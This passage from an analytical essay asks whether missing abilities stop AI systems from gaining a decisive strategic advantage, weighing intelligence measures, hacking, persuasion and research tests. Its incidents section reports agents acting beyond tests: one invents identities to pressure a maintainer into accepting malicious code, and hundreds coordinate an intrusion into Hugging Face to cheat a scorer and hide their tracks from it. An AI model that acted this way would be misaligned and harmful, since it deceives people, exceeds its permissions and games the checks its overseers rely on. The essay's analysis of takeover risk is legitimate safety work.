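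Even for prediction, scoring each question fairly doesn't determine who is the better predictor overall. If one forecaster is excellent on weather and poor on wars, and another has the opposite strengths, which of them scores higher depends on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

The comparison with engines suggests that a critic should look for work an AI fails to do. Lacking pistons is not a defect in an electric motor if it can do the work required. Similarly, a critic who points out that an AI lacks human-like memory still has to name something it predicts or steers badly as a result.

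### One mechanism that a system has or lacks

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 online essay, instead locates general intelligence in an internal mechanism that a system either has or lacks. The essay associates its pessimism about AI risk with Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, but does not claim to represent their views. Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison with engines suggests that very different mechanisms could do the same work.

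The essay relies on analogies to Turing-completeness and probability theory. A Turing-complete machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or does not, and even very simple machines can have it. Probability theory follows from a few plausible requirements on good reasoning. According to the essay, people also have a universal ability, because with pen and paper they can model any system that mathematics can describe, from subatomic particles to geopolitics. An agent in a world much larger than its own mind would need the same ability, since it could not know in advance what it would have to understand.

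Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the generality of the human brain on similar grounds. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply also weakens the essay's analogy, because an AI competing for power would face deadlines. A Turing-complete computer is useless for forecasting tomorrow's weather if the calculation takes it a year.

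The essay does allow for differences in degree. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size, and an AI might likewise have the mechanism but make little use of it at first. Such an AI would behave mostly like one without the mechanism, so its developers might not notice what they had built.

If general intelligence is a single mechanism, a gap in an AI's abilities could mean that it lacks the mechanism and will fail at anything truly new. But an AI that has the mechanism could learn to close the same gap, perhaps quickly. It would also be hard to make a capable AI safe by removing one dangerous ability. The essay likens removing an AI's ability to deceive while keeping its engineering skill to building a machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

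The view is hard to test from outside. In one of the essay's examples, a language model is told that a made-up word equals −1 and correctly adds 3 to it. The essay explains this as filling in a blank in a stored procedure. It suggests that models have such procedures for almost every subject but cannot create new ones. On this account, an impressive success does not prove that a model has the mechanism, and a failure does not prove that the model lacks it, because people also fail at many things. The essay accepts that outside tests cannot settle the question for language models. It guesses that they lack the mechanism, but it was written before developers trained models to reason at length. A critic who relied on this view could therefore conclude very little from any single gap in a model's abilities.

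### Many abilities and no single scale

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes intelligence as a set of devices, each with its own knowledge of a particular kind of problem. A device for simulating the climate, for example, is no help in winning friends. He objects that people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a limitless power to solve any problem. He adds that a mind gains knowledge by testing explanations against the world, which it cannot do merely by thinking faster.

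Pinker is right that an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without being good at conspiracy. But even if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, as he argues, one AI could still have the abilities that bring power. Companies have reason to build several of them, since customers will pay for programming, research and business planning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop a similar view in more detail. They too define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they deny that it can be used to rank minds on a single scale. A ranking would require a list of all the relevant tasks and a weight for each, and schemes that are about equally reasonable would give the same system very different scores. Legg and Hutter's scheme, which gives more weight to simple environments,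 would be one of many.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant system" for an AI that far surpasses people in some areas and falls far below them in others. Schneider considers current chatbots to be savant systems. To match an ordinary person, they would have to become worse at some things as well as better at others. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. A critic who won't worry about AI until it has every human ability would be making this mistake.

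Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that one ridiculous error shows little about a system's general intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program give a picture a completely wrong label by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics conclude that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans are stupid. They cite experiments suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see.

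The comparison with illusions is fair as a point about intelligence, but it is less reassuring for an AI that has enemies. Opponents would search for its blind spots and exploit them repeatedly, as a magician exploits ours. An error too rare to affect the AI's average performance could still be fatal if an opponent could trigger it at will.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that even humans lack general intelligence. They say people seem general only because they don't notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. If they are right, humans became the dominant species as specialists. This counts against the necessity premise, because there is then no obvious reason why an AI would have to be a generalist to replace them.

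The lack of a neutral scale also matters less here than it might seem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. In a struggle for power, these are much narrower than all possible goals in all possible environments. It is clear that neither an octopus nor a chess program could run a coup, even though deciding which is more intelligent would require arbitrary choices.

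### A list with a score

In an earlier paper on national security, Hendrycks and two co-authors called the term AGI too vague for policy. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to make it precise in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of mental tests. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

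The definition scores ten broad abilities at up to 10 points each, and a full score of 100 per cent means AGI. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
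| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points measure how closely an AI resembles an educated adult, not whether it could defeat one. Of the listed abilities, planning comes closest to being necessary for dominance, but it is worth only 1 point, the same as musical judgement, while a natural-sounding synthetic voice is worth 3. An AI that could not plan could therefore score 99 per cent, whereas one that could neither hear nor speak would score at most 90 per cent, even if it had every other ability.

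Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that could engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or keep themselves running and defend their existence. They do not claim that an AI must be AGI to be dangerous, and a system might do one of these things with a modest total score.

Hendrycks and colleagues also try to test whether a system has human abilities, rather than whether it can complete a task by other means, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a long record each time it needs a fact. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and will not scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the workaround would fail in a long campaign. But if a workaround is good enough for the task, the AI can do the same harm as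 it would with the human ability.

"A Definition of AGI" compares the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. How well this comparison fits depends on which part is weak, since a car needs a working fuel pump to move but not a working radio. Giving all ten abilities equal weight cannot reflect this difference.

Other lists based on the same theory are quite different. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its measure of generality, citing the importance of the body in human thought. On that measure, a system that averaged 60 on the cognitive tests and zero on the physical ones would score 30. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes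 that the theory does not specify how to weight the abilities or combine the scores, although these choices can decide whether a system counts as AGI.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that such choices always reflect somebody's values. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar home, while Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether it can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. The second test is more relevant to world power, but it would be a poor way to judge whether somebody is an educated adult.

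### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Suppose testers score two systems out of 100 on four abilities. The uneven system scores 90 on three abilities and 10 on the fourth, and the even system scores 60 on all four.

| Scoring rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |
| Average without the fourth ability | 90 | 60 |

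The ordinary average lets high scores make up for low ones. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a low score pulls the result down more. A low score has a still larger effect on the harmonic mean, and the strictest method counts only the lowest score. The weights also matter, since even on the ordinary average the uneven system falls behind if the fourth ability carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

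None of these rules is correct for every purpose. If the fourth ability is cooking and the question is who could take over a bank, testers should ignore it, and the uneven system wins easily. If the fourth ability is planning and every route requires a score of at least 40, the uneven system has no route, however good its other scores are. Testers have to know what gaining power requires before they can choose a rule, so they can't learn it from the score.

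Something similar happens with real models. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the ordinary average can hide a complete lack of some essential ability. He recalculated Hendrycks and colleagues' published results, and GPT-5 scored 58 on the ordinary average (they reported 57), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. He prefers to average the scores from a range of means, from lenient to strict, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

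The geometric mean of 16 depends on how Fourati treated scores of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 per cent, the result would have been about 39. He also considered a future model that matched GPT-5 except for a score of 30 per cent on memory storage. This would raise the ordinary average by only 3 points, but it would raise the geometric mean from 16 to roughly 55.

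Fourati defends his measure by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores of about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because percentages on different tests are hard to compare. His best argument is that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. But multiplying the scores treats every ability on the list as necessary, the same assumption that makes multiplied risk factors misleading.

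### Whether AI test scores rise together

If abilities were largely separate, a model's score on one test would be a poor predictor of its scores on others. Among people, those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible, usually 40 to 50 per cent. This makes it hard to accept Chilson and Schwitzgebel's remark that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, though the general factor leaves about half of the variation to more specific abilities.

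Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models, using public scores from March 2024. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of 3,862 models, which left 591 for the main analysis, and compared them on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so the range of abilities tested was narrower than in a full human test. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac called the result a factor of general ability rather than artificial general intelligence.

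Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed the pattern over time using scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five main tests.

| Sample | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | Various | 40–50% |
| 591 models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| 19 models, Krakauer | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, after removing the trend over time | 5 | 77% |
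| 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer | 4 | 92% |
| 4 models from September 2024 onwards, Krakauer | 4 | 64% |

The 90 per cent is partly due to newer models being better at everything. Krakauer removed this effect by comparing each model's score with the one its release date would predict, and one factor still explained 77 per cent. The drop to 64 per cent coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length, and Krakauer suggests that AI abilities are becoming more specialised. But the drop is based on four models, too few to confirm it. When he instead kept adding models to a single sample, the share on the same four tests never fell below 90 per cent.

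Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor hides. However, subtracting something close to the average from five scores leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models' abilities are. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, though 19 models is a small sample for such fine distinctions.

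The research organisation Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number for each model. The index is convenient for tracking overall progress, especially when models have taken different tests. But combining results this way assumes that one number is a reasonable summary, so the index is not separate evidence for a general ability.

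### Why a common factor need not be a mechanism

A factor describes differences between models, so finding one does not show that a matching mechanism exists inside any of them. Suppose a company builds three models, each from three separate programs for algebra, translation and chess. It spends little on the first model, more on the second and most on the third, so they score 20, 50 and 80 on every test. The scores correlate perfectly because they all depend on the company's spending, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet nothing inside any model connects the three abilities, and deleting the best model's chess program would leave its algebra as good as before.

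Real language models are much more integrated than this, but similar explanations could account for part of the pattern. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known tests. Size matters too, since Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Skills may also help each other develop, as reading helps with math word problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues stress that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causes of the same correlations.

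Factor studies also provide no information about an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with any other test. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although their totals were 30 points apart. One factor might explain 90 per cent of the variation in the other tests even if every model had the same serious weakness.

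The tests in these two studies consisted mainly of short programming tasks and questions with checkable answers. None required a model to run an organisation for a year or keep a secret from suspicious colleagues. The general factor therefore helps predict how a model will do on similar tests, but how well it predicts strategic competence is unknown.

### What a missing ability might mean

An AI may lack an ability because it has a more general deficit, because it has not learned the ability yet, or because it has an isolated weakness. The critic's argument is strongest in the first case, because a general deficit would hinder several routes to power.

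One failure is rarely enough to show that an AI lacks general competence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, in which case it would fail nine out of ten simple tasks. Otherwise, it is a strange intelligence that fails half of the tasks critics choose to expose its weaknesses. A single failure raises the chance that it lacks general competence only to about 31 per cent. Failures on five unrelated tasks would raise it to about 83 per cent, if the failures are independent under both hypotheses. Critics should therefore look for failures in many different areas instead of collecting more examples of the same failure.

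The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give mixed evidence about whether further learning fills gaps. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 improved on three of them but still scored zero on the fourth, memory storage. The gains in vision and hearing partly reflect new kinds of input that developers added, because GPT-4 could not process images or audio in these tests. Reasoning, which rose from 0 to 7 points, is a clearer example of improvement. Better general performance therefore does not guarantee that a particular gap will close. That may depend on whether developers work on it directly.

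An isolated weakness may make little difference even if an AI never overcomes it. Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities therefore answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI need not exceed people on all of them. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a set of separate devices, a few of those devices might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But Sotala's reply shows only that such an AI is possible. Anyone who claims that a particular AI is dangerous still has to show that it has the right combination of abilities.

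Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into high scores. Success at IQ-test puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but there is no guarantee that it does in a machine. GPT-5 earned the full point for planning in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, where the sample planning question is about fitting a trip to three cities around the available flights. A perfect travel plan does not show that a system could hold a coalition together while rivals tried to break it up. Passing difficult exams is not enough reason to credit an AI with strategic skill, just as one silly mistake is not enough reason to dismiss it.

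Checklists are still useful for settling these arguments. Anyone can check whether a system remembers today what a user told it yesterday, whereas a vague claim that AI lacks real understanding is hard to refute. Checklists also show bottlenecks that a total score would hide. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's full profile because a score of 90 per cent could conceal what they call a form of "amnesia". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also favour profiles. They treat an AI agent's generality separately from its autonomy, its effectiveness and the complexity of its goals, which allows for a system that is narrow but acts with little supervision.

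A checklist for strategic danger would have to differ from a checklist for human likeness. It would weight long-term planning and detecting deception more heavily, and leave out musical judgement. It would also set minimum levels of ability for each route to power, since a surplus of one ability may not make up for a shortage of another. Testers would let the system use whatever notes, software and hired help it could get outside the test. A system that remembered nothing on its own but worked reliably from a notebook would then pass the memory test for any route on which it could keep the notebook.

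## What AI systems with known gaps have done

What AI systems have done so far gives some evidence about whether notes, software and sheer numbers can make up for an AI's gaps. Today's models have no bodies, often judge distances badly and tend to overlook unexpected findings. Researchers have tested them on hacking, long projects, research and persuasion. In July 2026, some AI agents attacked real targets without permission.

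The setting matters as much as the score when interpreting these results. A simulated network may have no one defending it. Volunteers in an experiment are real people, but they have agreed to take part and have little at stake. The incidents were the only cases in which the agents dealt with people who had not agreed to a test.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

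A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news site The Decoder. With so few attempts, the improvement could be chance. But the later version also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier one had failed to complete.

Finishing all 32 steps requires high reliability. If the steps were equally hard and independent, and the agent had one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish three attempts in ten. At 90 per cent, it would finish only about one attempt in 29. The real agents could retry, so their first-try success rate may have been lower. Retrying carried no risk, because the network had no active defenders and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not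 say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with automated protection software and no planted route for an attacker. The task was to gain administrative control of the computers in the fictional company's research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December.

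| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, which weakens the objection that an AI without much money could achieve little.

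AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser might improve the results. But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No person or AI responded to the intrusion, AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

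These results make it hard to argue that an AI needs a body or human-like common sense to be a good hacker. They don't show how well an AI would do against defenders who noticed it and fought back.

### Long tasks

Gaining power would probably take much longer than breaking into one network. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to measure the length of task an AI agent can handle. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes current values in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

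The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives values from METR's data in October 2026, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success but about 70 minutes for 80 per cent. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

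Even an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each task would seldom complete a long series of them unless it could retry those it failed, and retrying helps only with some tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would therefore have helped with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it always failed.

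When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models' true horizons could be well above 16 hours, but the test cannot measure how far above. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

Even an accurate horizon of several weeks would be limited evidence about strategy. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can score. The people it times lack the background knowledge of somebody who already does the job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. It also expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, so an agent could have a horizon of days in programming but only minutes in office politics.

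### Research without an answer key

Much research can't be scored automatically, and neither can a struggle for power. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how AI agents handle such research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

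The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

How the two agents failed is more informative than their scores. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also ignored explicit instructions about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring.

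An AI that behaved like this while seeking power would be in serious trouble, because it would stick to a failing plan after repeated warnings. A lack of hands would affect only some routes to power, but judgement this poor would affect nearly all of them. Poor judgement therefore supports the critics' argument better than most of the missing traits they name.

But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues considered the quality unmistakably poor. They repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software and saw nearly all the same failures. The models were also older than those that solved Zero Energy.

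AISI reported that the newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools in that test. This may mean that AI research skills improved within months. It may also reflect the task, because an agent can tell whether it has gained control of a computer but has no equally clear sign that a research question is worth pursuing. Separating these explanations would require giving the newer models open-ended questions too.

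### Persuading people

Persuasion has no answer key either, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

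The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

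| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters.

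Each of the AI's replies was about as persuasive as an expert's, and the AI came out ahead because it wrote more. This resembles Nintil's picture of an AI that persuades no better than the best humans but works much faster. Persuaders who made more factual claims had more effect, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. A dishonest AI might therefore do well in a short conversation, though it would have more trouble over months, when people could check its claims.

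The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

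An AI recruiting allies would need much stronger and more lasting influence than these experiments showed. Someone renting servers for it or hiding its activities would have to continue even when friends or the police asked questions. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger and had at most £1 to give away, whereas people outside an experiment can stop reading. However, an AI could talk to the same person every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Experienced negotiators or trusted friends might also be more persuasive than the people in these experiments.

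### Guiding novices in a laboratory

An AI that needed laboratory work done could try to guide somebody through it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 participants to use either ordinary Internet sources alone or those sources plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

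The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a large effect, with AI reducing the success rate by as much as three-quarters or multiplying it by as much as 2.6.

Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong information on the task requiring the most specialised design work, and both groups named YouTube as their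 most helpful source.

The value of videos fits the earlier point about unwritten knowledge, since a video can show a novice what a written explanation leaves out. The trial suggests that an AI from mid-2025 could not simply turn willing beginners into competent technicians. It provides little evidence about newer models, and none about an AI allied with an experienced scientist. The participants also chose what to ask, whereas an AI with its own plan would presumably give instructions and check the results.

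### Incidents outside the tests

In late July 2026, during AISI's tests of hacking skill, some agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the Internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

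All the attempts failed. AISI says in its technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that it knows of no real-world harm and is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. According to Scientific American, the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. The behaviour shows that an AI may deceive people without being asked to, but one alert person was enough to stop this attempt. A single refusal is weak evidence about how other maintainers would have responded.

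The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. It began in an OpenAI test of hacking skill, in which many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI confirmed the estimate of 700, according to Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face*.

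The agents coordinated on a scale that would be difficult for strangers. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. Agents adopted shared signals for stopping or vetoing an action, though they still sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of completing their task, because the results would help the group. An AI that treats itself as replaceable can take such risks, as the earlier discussion of survival suggested. METR thinks the group reached goals that similar agents would probably not have reached alone.

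The AI systems did all this without bodies, and apparently without greed, ambition or a desire to rule. METR attributes their cooperation partly to a general inclination to help their peers. That inclination might count as a social drive in a broad sense, but it need not involve any feeling.

But despite their numbers, the agents shared a mistake and spent days trying to get round a check in the scorer that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. By 13 July they had not found a general way to cheat. They also depended on computers they did not control. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators, for reasons METR could not establish. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and the company cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

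The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. The company detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Using AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of days.

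This supports the view that people with AI tools can keep up with hostile AI, although the first tools Hugging Face tried failed. These commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use a model that it could run on its own computers.

METR's findings are also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents broke further into its systems after that date, so the episode did not end when the agents were shut out of Hugging Face.

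No agent in either incident is known to have gained lasting control of anything important, or to have beaten an opponent who knew about the attack and was free to respond. Hundreds of agents working together held their position inside one company for a few days, which is far from a major strategic advantage, let alone a decisive one.

However, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to hold territory or build up resources, so their failure to gain lasting power is weak evidence about what they could have done if they had sought it. They also made little effort to avoid human attention, since METR found that their attempts to disguise their actions in the records were aimed at the automatic scorer. An AI that expected human opposition might have acted more slowly and tried harder to avoid notice.

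People can already supply the aims that these agents lacked. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. If people directed those attacks, the attacks are evidence about humans who use AI rather than about AI acting for itself. Tests could partly show how either kind of attacker would fare against alert defenders. After its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI said it planned to use simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

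## Forecasting from lists of missing abilities

A critic may accept that an AI could one day gain a decisive strategic advantage but argue that this is far off, because AI systems still lack some ability and nobody knows how to give it to them. This argument supports a distant date only if the ability is necessary for gaining the advantage, AI systems will continue to lack it for a long time, and the test that revealed the gap measures the ability itself.

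A critic who is 80 per cent sure of each of these three claims, on independent grounds, should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three are true. The missing ability would therefore not be a strong reason to think dominance is far off, though it might be far off for other reasons.

### Learning on the job

Much of the recent debate concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so the model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless somebody stores notes for it.

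The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to use models for work on his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 on simple writing tasks and found that, unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

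Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argues would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point that human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory. He expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

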